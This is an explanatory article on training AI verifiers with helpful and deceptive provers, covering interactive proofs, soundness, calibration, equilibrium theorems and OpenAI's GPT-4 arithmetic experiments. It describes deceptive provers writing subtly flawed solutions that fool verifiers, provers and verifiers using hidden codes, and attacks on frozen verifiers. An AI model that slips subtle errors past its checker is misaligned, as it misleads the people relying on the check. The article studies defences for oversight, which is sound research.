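# Training AI Verifiers with Both Helpful and Deceptive Provers

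## What is a verifier, and who are the two provers?

A verifier is a model that judges whether another model's answer is correct. The other model, called the prover, is usually more capable and gives an argument with its answer, such as a worked solution, a proof, or code with an explanation of why it works. One way to train a verifier is to give it arguments from two provers with opposite aims. A helpful prover earns reward for correct answers that the verifier accepts, while a deceptive prover earns reward for incorrect answers that the verifier accepts. Researchers hope that enough practice on skilled deception will make the verifier hard to manipulate, so that people can rely on it when they cannot check the work themselves.

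People are often in that position already. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, give users derivations and audits that they could not have produced themselves. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, start by observing that reading such an argument is not enough for a user to know whether to accept its conclusion.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that more accurate models did not justify their answers in ways that made their mistakes easier to spot. Raters saw an answer with its justification and judged whether the answer was correct. Their scores weighted right and wrong answers equally, so a rater who accepted everything scored no better than chance. Across seven models and five sets of questions, raters' scores tended to be among the lowest for the most accurate models, mostly because raters did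 worse on those models' wrong answers. For one small model, the justification exposed 72% of the errors that raters had missed when they saw the answer alone. That figure was 60% after the model was trained further on preferences between responses.

The raters in these comparisons were language models. Zhu and colleagues checked them against 19 undergraduates, who judged answers to competition mathematics correctly 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. The difference is about four judgements in 150 and may be noise, but the justifications did not help.

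### One problem, two solutions

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes some of the wrong solutions that its deceptive prover wrote to school arithmetic problems. A good example is its solution to the following problem. Tom and Jerry want to paint three rooms of 600, 300 and 250 square feet. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet, and they split the cost equally. How much does each of them pay?

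A correct solution adds the areas of the rooms to get 1,150 square feet, divides by 400 to get 2.875, and rounds up to 3 gallons, which cost $150, or $75 each. The deceptive prover's solution also gets 1,150 square feet, but gives 3.25 as the result of dividing by 400. It then rounds up to 4 gallons, which cost $200, or $100 each. The rest of the reasoning is correct, including the remark that nobody can buy part of a gallon, and the verifier gave the solution a high score. Less subtle deception can fool a poor verifier. Earlier in the same project, a solution received a high score even though it drifted from a question about glasses of lemonade into remarks on the families of women who sell it.

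The verifier takes a problem and one solution and returns a score. In the theory, the score is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the solution is correct. A program checks correctness by comparing only the final answer with the known one, so a solution with muddled steps still counts as correct if it happens to reach the right answer.

A verifier is complete if it accepts correct answers when a helpful prover supports them, as with the $75 solution. It is sound if nothing a deceptive prover writes can make it accept an incorrect answer. A verifier needs both properties, since one that rejects every answer is sound but useless. Soundness is much harder to establish because it has to hold against every possible bad argument, while completeness requires only one good argument per problem.

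Papers define completeness differently. Kirchner and colleagues count a system as complete only if the helpful prover always gets the answer right and the verifier always accepts it. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that a realistic model fails on some problems while giving perfectly checkable solutions to others. They require only that the verifier accept whenever the prover is right. Their definition is better for studying the verifier because it does not count the prover's mistakes against the verifier. For soundness, Kirchner and colleagues consider only attackers from the same model family as the helpful prover, so a verifier that is sound by their definition can still be fooled by a stronger attacker.

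### Interactive proofs

The terms "verifier" and "prover" come from theoretical computer science. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power.

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard example with two graphs, which are networks of points connected by lines. The prover claims that the graphs are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. No known short certificate lets a verifier check such a claim quickly in every case. Instead, the verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles its labels, sends the result to the prover and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs differ,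 a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same apart from their labels, the shuffled copy could have come from either, so the prover can only guess, with an even chance of being right. The chance that a false claim passes 20 independent rounds is 1 in 2^20, or less than one in a million, so the verifier can test the claim without working out for itself whether the graphs differ.

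Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, whose motivating case is a weak model that checks a strong model's code, state the general definition with two error tolerances, ε_c and ε_s, which must add up to less than 1:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, the verifier accepts the honest prover's case with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whatever prover it faces.

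In the graph example ε_c is 0 and ε_s, after 20 rounds, is 1 in 2^20.

Those guarantees are theorems about a fixed algorithm. A neural network that learns its own rule for accepting solutions has no such theorem, so researchers measure completeness and soundness instead. They measure completeness as the share of the helpful prover's correct solutions that the verifier accepts. They measure soundness by how rarely the verifier accepts wrong solutions from the attackers they have trained, and the result covers only those attackers.

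### How the players learn

The verifier learns by supervised training. It receives solutions labelled "correct" or "incorrect", and an algorithm adjusts it until its scores fit the labels. The provers learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts, each attempt gets a number called the reward, and an algorithm makes the kinds of attempt with higher rewards more likely. On the paint problem, the helpful prover's reward rises with the verifier's score for a $75 solution, and the deceptive prover's reward rises with the verifier's score for a solution with any other answer. The two kinds of training alternate, so the $100 solution that fooled one verifier can become a labelled example for the next.

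There are three common ways to supply the two roles. One is to use a single prover that always argues for "yes", as Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. In one of their tasks, the verifier decides whether an image contains a blue plus sign, and the prover sends it a pair of coordinates. If there is a plus, the prover helps by sending its position. If there is none, the prover tries to deceive the verifier by sending the position of the most plus-like patch it can find. The prover's role therefore depends on the true answer to each question, and the share of deceptive evidence equals the share of questions whose true answer is "no".

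Kirchner and colleagues instead use one model and tell it which role to play, choosing each role with equal probability. They ask the deceptive role for a subtle flaw as a "study aid" and warn it of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious. Kim and Lee also use one model and equal probabilities, but their model rewrites an existing solution instead of solving the problem afresh. They give the deceptive role the true answer, so it does not need to solve the problem to get it wrong. Using a single model takes fewer resources, but the roles can interfere with each other. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and they suspect that sharing a network caused this.

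The remaining option is to train two separate models. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) call the helpful prover Merlin, the deceptive one Morgana and the verifier Arthur. Each prover picks out part of an image, and Arthur has to name the image's class from that part without knowing who chose it. Arthur may also answer "Don't know!", which counts as a success against Morgana. After training, the user can drop Morgana and keep Merlin. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) builds on this setup and also lets the verifier abstain.

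Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, have a language-model relative of it. A model solves a mathematics problem and then receives a comment, from a helpful critic if the solution was wrong and from a misleading critic if it was right. It has to decide whether to revise, with no word on the critic's intent. (Confusingly, they call this model the prover, although it does the judging.)

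The choice between these schemes affects how evenly matched the provers are. A single model playing both roles has much the same abilities in each, while two separate models can come to differ in skill.

### One argument at a time, or both

In all of these schemes, the verifier judges one argument at a time. It receives either the $75 solution or the $100 solution, and to catch the wrong one it has to redo the division, or at least treat it as suspect. The job is easier with both solutions, because comparing them shows that one gets 2.875 from the division and the other gets 3.25. One multiplication then shows which is right, since 3.25 times 400 is 1,300.

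In the setup researchers call debate, two opposing provers argue before one judge. In consultancy, the judge hears a single prover, who may be arguing for the right or the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues use a single prover, reasoning that a user typically has one model's answer to review.

Training on both provers does not require them to debate. The training method of Kirchner and colleagues compares the verifier's scores for a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, but the verifier scores each solution without seeing the other.

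### Calibration

A verifier that returns a number invites people to act on the number, for instance to accept a solution at 0.95 and look again at 0.6. That makes sense only if the numbers are calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual definition: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

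Researchers measure a model's miscalibration by sorting its predictions into bins by confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Suppose a verifier assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 60 solutions, of which 45 are correct, and 0.2 to another 40, of which 8 are correct. The gap is 0.15 in the first bin and zero in the second, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09.

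A model can be accurate without being well calibrated, or the reverse. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than a 5-layer one but far too confident. A verifier that assigns a probability of 0.5 to every solution, on a set where half are correct, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. Some verifiers don't produce probabilities. Kirchner and colleagues trained theirs on comparisons, so its scores rank solutions and would have to be converted into probabilities before calibration could be measured.

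*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that language models are generally overconfident in their own answers, with little difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. For one group of wrong answers, the models' confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user and as high as 60% when it came from the model itself.

A deceptive prover can make a verifier miscalibrated without changing it, because calibration also depends on which solutions the verifier scores. For example, a verifier that gives 0.8 to 100 ordinary solutions, 80 of them correct, is calibrated at that score. If a deceptive prover then finds a style of wrong solution that also scores 0.8 and submits 100 of those, only 40% of the 200 solutions with that score are correct.

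Several questions remain about a verifier trained this way. Does it still reject wrong answers when a new deceptive prover trains against it? How much of its evidence should come from each prover, and would too much deception make it less confident in the $75 solution as well? The provers may also be badly matched, with the deceptive one more skilled than the helpful one, or both much more skilled than the verifier. And when the verifier reports 80%, can people trust that figure, either on ordinary solutions or on solutions that a prover wrote to mislead it?

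## Why does the verifier need both provers?

A verifier that trains with only one of the two provers can earn a perfect training score with a useless rule. If its prover is always helpful, the two can converge on a code unrelated to the evidence, and anyone who works out the code can use it to fool the verifier. If its prover is always deceptive, the verifier can reject everything.

### Only a helpful prover

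Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of classifying photographs as boats or islands. Sea and sky appear equally in both classes, so a patch of either is no evidence of a photograph's class. Merlin, the helpful prover, sees the whole photograph and cuts out a patch. Arthur, the verifier, has to name the class from the patch alone.

Suppose Merlin always sends Arthur a patch of sea from the boat photographs and a patch of sky from the island photographs. Arthur learns to answer "boat" when it sees sea and "island" when it sees sky, and is right every time. Neither player can score higher, yet the patches contain no evidence for the answer, because Merlin has classified the photograph and is using the patch as a code for its class. Arthur would be just as accurate if Merlin had sent a piece of the boat.

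The code stops working once Morgana, the deceptive prover, joins in. Given a boat photograph, Morgana sends a patch of sky, and Arthur answers "island". Given an island photograph, it sends sea, and Arthur answers "boat". Arthur can't tell who sent a patch, so sky is no longer evidence for either class, and the safest response is "Don't know!". Arthur has to give the same response when Merlin sends sky, so Merlin gains nothing by sending it. Only patches that appear in a single class, such as part of a hull, still work for Merlin. Arthur can rely on a hull because Morgana can't cut one out of an island photograph.

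This depends on Morgana being able to send only what is in the photograph. A language model has no such limit, and can perfectly imitate the helpful prover's layout and tone. But it can't write a solution to the paint problem that ends in $100 without including a wrong step. If the deceptive prover copies everything else, the verifier can tell the two provers' solutions apart only by finding that step.

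Neural networks do find such codes when training rewards using them. Wäldchen and colleagues trained Arthur on census records to accept men and reject women, and let Merlin show him one entry from each record. They penalised Merlin for showing the entry for sex. When Morgana had no weight in Arthur's loss, Merlin showed the education entry for men and the working-hours entry for women, so Arthur discriminated successfully without seeing the entry for sex. Someone inspecting the entries might have concluded that the decisions depended on education and working hours.

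With enough weight on Morgana to keep soundness at 90% or more, Merlin went back to showing the entry for sex despite the same penalty. A penalty almost three times as large made Merlin hide it, but accuracy then fell to 45%, close to chance.

Morgana can break arbitrary codes but not correlations that really exist in the data, so some indirect signals remain. Wäldchen and colleagues deleted the entries for marital status and relationship from the records because both correlate strongly with sex. When they left those entries in, Merlin could use them to tell Arthur a person's sex.

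### Only a deceptive prover

Arthur's training loss has a part for each prover, and a number γ between 0 and 1 sets their weights:

- On Merlin's patch, with weight 1 − γ: −log P(correct class)
- On Morgana's patch, with weight γ: −log [P(correct class) + P("Don't know!")]

If γ is 1, only Morgana's patches count toward the loss, so Arthur can answer "Don't know!" to everything and get a loss of −log 1, which is zero. If γ is 0, only Merlin's patches count, and the sea-and-sky code also gives a loss of zero. Wäldchen and colleagues generally set γ above 0.5 because they always want good soundness.

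A verifier of written solutions can take the same shortcut. If all its training solutions come from a deceptive prover that never gets the answer right, every label is "incorrect", and the verifier can fit the labels perfectly by scoring every solution 0. It then also gives 0 to the $75 solution. No model earns reward for correct solutions that are easy to check, so none learns to write them.

The verifier needs convincing solutions, both correct and incorrect, and using two provers with assigned roles is one way to guarantee a supply. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a single prover with no assigned role, rewarded only by the verifier's score, and took correct and incorrect solutions from it. This made verifiers somewhat more robust, but there was not enough evidence to say that it made solutions easier for people to judge.

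### Attacking a frozen verifier

Anil and colleagues compared training with and without deception on two small tasks. Their prover argues for "yes" whether or not that is true. In the comparison condition, which they call collaborative, the prover always argues for the true answer.

In the simpler task, the verifier guesses a hidden bit, 0 or 1, from a single token that the prover picks from 16. The prover always argues that the bit is 1. It can't send the token "1" when the bit is 0, or the token "0" when the bit is 1, but the other 14 tokens are always available. The token "1" therefore proves that the bit is 1, and a sound verifier answers 1 only when it receives that token. The verifier learned this rule after about 400 training steps. Under collaborative training, any code works if it gives the two bits different tokens. The prover and verifier might use token 7 for a 1 and token 9 for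 a 0, and be right every time.

In the other task, FindThePlus, the verifier looks for a blue plus sign. Each image is a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue pixels containing one plus, three pixels across, that is either red or blue. The verifier can process only part of the image, so it relies on the prover's message to find the right place, though it can ignore the message.

Accuracy during training is a poor measure of success in either task. A verifier may be accurate because it has picked up the prover's "tell", some irrelevant feature of the messages that happens to go with the right answer. Anil and colleagues therefore froze each verifier and attacked it in two ways. They went on training the prover against it, and they also bypassed the prover and adjusted the messages directly with a numerical optimiser to push the verifier towards "yes". Every verifier still accepted all the true cases.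 They differed in the share of false cases they rejected:

| Task | Attack on the frozen verifier | Trained with deception | Trained collaboratively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden bit | Prover trained further | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Hidden bit | Messages optimised directly | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus | Prover trained further | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus | Messages optimised directly | 0.99 | 0.0 |

Anil and colleagues label these figures "precision", which normally means the share of accepted cases that are true. In their captions, they call the same figures specificity, which is the share of false cases that the verifier rejects. Only specificity fits the figures. If half the cases in a set are true, a verifier that accepts everything has a precision of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.

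The FindThePlus figures are also best cases. Anil and colleagues trained from four random seeds and report the best run, at the checkpoint where the frozen verifier was most robust to optimised messages. Performance fluctuated throughout training. The 0.99 therefore shows that the method can produce a verifier this robust on a toy problem, but not how often it will. The zeros are probably more informative, because they show total failure on about the easiest tasks of this kind.

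### Who moves first

Having a deceptive prover isn't enough, because the outcome also depends on the order in which the players commit to their strategies. A strategy is a complete rule of behaviour, such as the weights of a neural network. Anil and colleagues studied the equilibria, where no player gains by changing its strategy, under the eight possible orders of three events: the verifier chooses its strategy, the prover chooses its strategy, and the problem becomes known.

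| Order | Outcome at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | Complete and sound |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Complete and sound |
| Both players at once, then the problem | Complete and sound, or the verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover, verifier, problem | The prover sends nothing informative |
| The four orders in which the verifier chooses after the problem is known | The verifier has one fixed answer |

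The last row shows the "trivial verifier" failure. If the verifier chooses its strategy after seeing the problem, it can choose "always answer yes" when the correct answer is "yes". Its answer is then correct, but it has no rule for checking anything. This is like fitting a new network to each problem using that problem's label.

Anil and colleagues call the failure of the prover-first order "flood-the-zone", after the media strategy of spreading so much disinformation that people can't tell what is true. In the hidden-bit task, the prover's loss is −log P(verifier answers 1). If the prover commits to sending "1" when the bit is 1 and "0" when the bit is 0, the verifier learns to decode every message correctly. It then gives the answer 1 no probability when the bit is 0, which makes the prover's loss infinite. If the prover instead commits to sending the token "2" whatever the bit is, the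 verifier learns nothing and can only split its probability evenly. The prover's loss is then −log₂ ½, or 1 bit, so an uninformative prover does better than an honest one. Anil and colleagues also proved that gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, leads the prover to this behaviour in the hidden-bit task when it moves first.

If the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, a complete and sound protocol is stable, but so is an outcome in which the prover sends noise and the verifier ignores it. Listening to noise doesn't help the verifier, and the prover gains nothing by sending proofs that the verifier ignores. Neither can switch to the complete and sound protocol alone, so Anil and colleagues call this a coordination problem.

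Letting the verifier commit first, before it knows the problem, avoids all of this. It can't memorise one answer because it doesn't know which problem will come up, and it can't get stuck ignoring the prover because it takes the prover's response into account when it chooses. If the verifier commits to answering 1 only on the token "1", the prover's best response is to send that token whenever it can, and nothing the prover sends when the bit is 0 will help. The verifier's loss is then zero. Under any incomplete or unsound rule, the verifier errs on some problem, so its loss is above zero and it would do better to switch. Game theorists call this kind of stable outcome a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium.

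In their experiments, however, Anil and colleagues trained the players by alternating updates and looked for an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. They did this because calculating how the prover would respond to each change in the verifier often takes too much computation, and because every verifier-leading equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. They therefore needed another way to avoid the coordination problem. On FindThePlus, they taught the prover to solve the problem beforehand so that its first messages would be informative. On the hidden-bit task, they updated the verifier five times for each update of the prover. The attacks on the frozen verifier then served as a check that training had reached a verifier-leading equilibrium, since an attacker who responds to a fixed verifier is playing the verifier-leading game.

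### A theorem for written solutions

Kirchner and colleagues extended this theory from yes-or-no questions to solutions that a prover writes out, with separate helpful and deceptive roles. In their notation, x is a problem, h(x) and s(x) are the solutions of the helpful and the deceptive prover, v(x, z) is the verifier's score for a solution z, and c(x, z) is 1 if z is correct and 0 if not. E stands for the average over problems. The verifier maximises

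R_V = −½ E[l(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] − ½ E[l(v(x, s(x)), c(x, s(x)))]

where the loss l is zero when the score equals the correctness label and positive otherwise. The provers together maximise

R_P = ½ E[r(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] + ½ E[r(v(x, s(x)), 1 − c(x, s(x)))]

The reward r depends on the verifier's score and on whether the solution fits the prover's role. Any solution that fits the role must earn more than any solution that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, a higher score must earn more. For the deceptive prover, a $100 solution with a score of 0 therefore earns more than a $75 solution with a score of 1, and a $100 solution with a score of 0.9 earns even more.

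Without the terms for the deceptive prover, a verifier that gives every solution a score of 1 has zero loss as long as the helpful prover is always correct.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that, when the provers can be any functions from problems to solutions, the verifier and the helpful prover are complete and sound if and only if they are part of a verifier-leading equilibrium.

If a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound, they are in equilibrium with a deceptive prover that gives any wrong solution to each problem. The helpful prover can't get a higher reward because its solutions are all correct and score 1. The deceptive prover can't gain by switching to another wrong solution, because soundness means that every wrong solution scores 0. Switching to a correct solution would go against its role and lower its reward. The verifier can't improve because its loss is already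 zero.

For the other direction, start with an equilibrium. Some verifier can achieve zero loss, so the verifier that moves first must achieve it too. Three things could still be wrong, and each leads to a contradiction:

- The helpful prover gets some problem wrong. It could swap that one solution for a correct one and earn more, so this wasn't an equilibrium.
- The helpful prover is right on some problem but its solution scores less than 1. The verifier's loss is then above zero.
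- Some wrong solution z to a problem x scores above 0. Because the verifier's loss is zero, the deceptive prover's current solution to x either is wrong and scores 0, or is correct and scores 1. In both cases the deceptive prover would earn more by switching to z.

The soundness part of the proof relies on the deceptive prover because training can't cover every wrong solution that someone could write. If the deceptive prover always submits the wrong solution with the highest score, and that solution scores 0, then every other wrong solution also scores 0. The verifier therefore has to reject only one wrong solution per problem, provided it is the most convincing one.

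### Where the assumptions fail

The proof assumes that a prover can change its solution to one problem without changing any others. A neural network can't do that, because the same weights produce all its solutions. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that language models can represent only some of the functions the theorem covers. Language models are also probabilistic, whereas the theorem is about deterministic functions. A restricted deceptive prover weakens the soundness result because it may be unable to write the most convincing wrong solution.

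A prover may also fail to find the best response it is capable of. If the deceptive prover has never tried getting a division slightly wrong, a verifier that doesn't check division can have zero loss in training and still accept the $100 solution. Kirchner and colleagues say they have no formal guarantee of finding an equilibrium efficiently with neural networks, and that alternating between the players can at best approximate a local one. Hammond and Adam-Day describe an update rule that converges to a local verifier-leading equilibrium, with high probability, if the prover learns much faster than the verifier. But the rule requires a calculation with the inverse of a matrix that has a row and a column for every parameter of the prover, which is infeasible for a large model.

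Alternating training poses a further difficulty because it departs from the theory, in which the verifier anticipates how the provers will respond to its rule. Kirchner and colleagues instead train the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, so it learns to resist the attacks that worked before. Their most effective reward also breaks one of the theorem's conditions, because it penalizes all solutions with below-average scores equally, whether or not they fit the prover's role.

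The proofs depend most on the assumption that the verifier reaches zero loss. Kirchner and colleagues take this for granted, while Kim and Lee justify it by pointing to a perfect classifier, a verifier that scores every solution correctly. That is an odd thing to assume about a model that people use because it is weaker than the prover. Equilibrium requires somewhat less, since the verifier must reject every wrong solution but may also reject correct ones, as long as it accepts those that the helpful prover writes. A verifier could therefore accept only solutions that use short steps and skip none, and the helpful prover would have to write in that style.

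In Kim and Lee's version of the theorem, the helpful prover only rewrites a fixed model's solution, so it need not always be right. When that model is wrong, the helpful prover also argues for a wrong answer, and the verifier should reject both provers. This version still requires the verifier to have zero loss.

Wäldchen and colleagues object that a perfect strategy often doesn't exist. If Merlin can show only a few pixels, some images will have no patch that determines the class, and no training will produce a verifier that is both complete and sound. They instead prove bounds that allow for imperfect players, but these require extra assumptions about the data and about Morgana's strength relative to Merlin's.

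### Average error and the worst case

It might seem that a verifier with almost zero loss would be almost sound. It need not be, because the loss is an average over problems. Let e(x) be the verifier's error rate on problem x, and P(x) the probability that x comes up. The average error ε is the sum of P(x) × e(x) over all problems, so for any single problem

e(x) ≤ ε / P(x).

If ε is exactly zero, every e(x) is also zero, which is why the theorem can turn an average into a guarantee about every problem. But if ε is 0.001 and a problem comes up one time in a thousand, the bound on e(x) is 1, so the verifier may be wrong on that problem every time. This matters little to a user with ordinary questions, but someone who can choose the question could exploit it, for example by submitting the one kind of faulty program that the verifier always passes.

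A deceptive prover is only a partial solution. It looks for the worst argument on each problem, but the problems still come from a fixed distribution, and the training loss averages over them. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) sets a requirement with the same limit. Because a verifier that has learned from typical reasoning may fail on unusual reasoning, the paper requires the verifier to reject all false reasoning, however strange, on most problems from the distribution. The verifier may still fail on the few that remain.

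Hammond and Adam-Day show that the average can undermine the equilibrium theorem. Anil and colleagues' result requires a verifier that is never fooled, but much of the power of interactive proofs depends on tolerating a small chance of error. Hammond and Adam-Day call a protocol valid if its two errors add up to less than 1. They construct a small game with the same losses that Anil and colleagues used. A valid protocol exists in this game, but reaching a verifier-leading equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a protocol to be valid.

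The game has four possible inputs, 0 to 3, and the true answer is "yes" for the odd ones. Suppose the verifier accepts the messages 0, 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 3/8, 1, 5/8 and 0, and the prover sends 1 for odd inputs and 0 for even ones. The verifier then accepts every true claim, and no prover in the game can get it to accept a false claim with a probability above 5/8, so the protocol is valid. But it isn't an equilibrium, because the prover can lower its loss by sending 2 when the input is 2, which raises the chance of acceptance for that false claim from 3/8 to 5/8. This half of the result is fairly harmless, because the protocol stays valid after the prover switches.

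If one true claim makes up most of the cases, the verifier can reduce its average loss by getting that claim right at the expense of accuracy on rare ones. Its errors on the rare claims can then be so large that the protocol isn't valid, even though neither player would gain by changing its strategy.

To fix this, they replace the averages with maxima. Let W₁ be the verifier's highest error rate on any true claim and W₀ its highest error rate on any false claim. The verifier minimises W₁ + W₀, and the prover minimises W₁ − W₀. The prover therefore gains by helping the verifier with the true claim it most often rejects and by deceiving it about the false claim it most often accepts. Their Theorem 8 states that if any valid protocol exists, the valid protocols are exactly the approximate verifier-leading equilibria of this game. This holds because W₁ is the completeness error and W₀ the soundness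 error, so the verifier minimises the sum that defines validity.

A verifier can be valid even with error rates of 0.4 on true claims and 0.5 on false ones. But these rates hold for each claim separately, so the verifier can make both as small as needed by repeating the check with fresh random choices, as in the example with the two graphs. Repetition can't fix a verifier that has a low average error but always passes one particular bug.

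Minimising the verifier's worst-case error is hard because the worst problem may not be in the training data. Hammond and Adam-Day give conditions under which training on the average is good enough. The worst error in the data must be close to the worst error overall, and the rule that does best on average must also do nearly as well as possible on the worst case in the data. They say these conditions can hold when a problem is "regular" enough, but not always. The alternative is to add another adversary. The deceptive prover chooses the argument, while this adversary would choose the claims, one true and one false, on which the verifier is most likely to err. This requires a source of hard claims with known answers, which may not exist.

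They also measured something close to the worst case in practice. GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, had to judge whether Python programs met their specifications, with GPT-4o as the prover. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. They ran the exchange ten times for each program and counted the programs that the verifier got wrong every time. Most of the protocols they tried left fewer such programs than a verifier trained alone. Sometimes replacing the verifier's guess with the true label during training reduced the number of these programs for every protocol, but it raised average accuracy for some protocols and lowered it for others. Average accuracy was thus a poor guide to how often the verifier failed consistently. None of these verifiers were trained on the worst-case loss, so the experiment doesn't test Theorem 8 directly.

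Zhang and colleagues get a guarantee for each claim without training for it. In one of their examples, a language model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks one of the schedule's J requirements, chosen at random. If there is a conflict, the check finds it with probability at least 1/J. This guarantee is weak for a long schedule, but it holds for every schedule and every prover, however persuasive, and more checks strengthen it. It depends on the structure of the task, so it is available only where someone can find a check like this. Zhang and colleagues also tested a language model as the verifier while another defended wrong answers. The verifier rejected most of those answers, but this result covers only the provers in the test.

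A learner can also make many more mistakes if it must be perfectly sound, meaning that it never accepts false reasoning. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) considers a learner that has to find the right verification rule among a finite number of candidates by judging one piece of reasoning after another. If the learner may wrongly accept as well as wrongly reject reasoning, it can follow the majority of the remaining rules. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so with 1,024 candidates it makes at most 10 mistakes. A perfectly sound learner can accept reasoning only when all the remaining rules accept it. In the worst case, each mistake eliminates a single rule, and the learner wrongly rejects 1,023 pieces of sound reasoning before it finds the right rule.

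## How robust do language-model verifiers become?

The theorems are about perfect players, so experiments are needed to show how close language models can come. The main experiment is still the one Kirchner and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2024. They trained models from the GPT-4 family on school arithmetic. Pretraining (initial training) took about a thousandth as much computation for their main verifier as for the prover. From round to round, new deceptive provers needed longer training to fool the verifier, but two of the three kinds of attack they tried kept working until round 4 (the first was round 0).

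### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues started with a public set of grade-school problems and added 100,000 more that they generated with ChatGPT. They randomly split the problems in half between the verifier and the prover, so the two models never trained on the same problem.

Each round starts with the verifier. It learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one wrong, and its task is to score the correct one higher. If V is the verifier's score, the loss on a pair is

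−log σ(V(correct) − V(wrong)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Suppose the $75 solution to the paint problem scores 2 and the $100 solution scores 1. The difference is 1, σ(1) is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31. This loss depends only on the difference, so adding 50 to every score on a problem would not change it. A second term, proportional to V², pulls the scores towards zero to keep them from drifting. In early trials, applying a standard loss to each solution separately led to much the same training dynamics, and Kirchner and colleagues chose the ranking loss for engineering convenience.

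The prover trains next. For each problem it gets a role, helpful or deceptive, and writes a batch of solutions for the verifier to score. The reward that worked best puts convincingness first. It compares each score with the batch average. A solution that scores no higher than average earns −1, whatever its answer. A solution above the average earns the difference if it fits the role and loses the same amount if it doesn't. Here is what four made-up solutions to the paint problem would earn in each role:

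| Answer | Verifier's score | Difference from average | Reward, deceptive role | Reward, helpful role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| $75 (correct) | 1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| $90 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| $60 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

The reward departs from the theorem in the deceptive role, where the prover gets a higher reward for the convincing $75 solution than for the unconvincing $60 one, even though its job was to be wrong.

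Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward closer to the theory, which gives a prover the verifier's score for a solution that fits its role and −2 for one that doesn't. It worked less well. The deceptive prover needed fewer steps to succeed in round 3 than in round 1, although it should have needed more, and the trend reversed only from round 5. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could identify which role wrote a solution instead of checking the work. They also say they may not have tuned this version properly.

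In the main training run, a round ends when the deceptive prover's wrong solutions score as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones. New solutions from both roles, half of them correct, then replace some of the older ones in the verifier's training data, so the total per problem stays the same. Both models return to their initial weights, and the next round begins.

According to OpenAI's public summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), this forces the prover to find a different trick in every round.

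The restart makes the results easier to interpret. The round 0 and round 3 verifiers start from the same network and train for the same length of time on the same number of solutions. If the round 3 verifier is more robust, the reason is probably what those solutions contain. The prover also starts from the same place each round, so it makes sense to compare how many steps it needs in different rounds.

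### How long an attack takes

During training, the deceptive prover did need more steps in later rounds. That could have been a side effect of the two roles sharing weights. Kirchner and colleagues therefore took the verifiers from five rounds and trained new provers against them that had only the deceptive role. They used three rewards:

- the convincingness-first reward from the main training run
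- the reward closer to the theory, which these verifiers had not faced in training
- the verifier's score alone, with nothing extra for being wrong

With either of the first two rewards, an attack counted as successful once 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct solutions from the same round. With the third reward, an attack counted as successful once fewer than 20% of the solutions were correct. The attack with the third reward tests whether the verifier is safe to use as a reward, because the prover can earn high scores with correct solutions and shifts to wrong ones only if they score higher.

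All three attacks needed more steps to find exploits against verifiers from later rounds. Against the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute, the first and third attacks still found exploits until round 4. The verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute was much more robust, and after round 0 none of the attacks beat it within 8,000 steps.

Kirchner and colleagues chose what share of the training data came from each earlier round by checking whether the smaller verifier's robustness rose across rounds. To some extent, then, they selected for the trend they report for that verifier. But they used the same mix for the larger verifier without tuning it again, and that verifier was more robust, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole trend.

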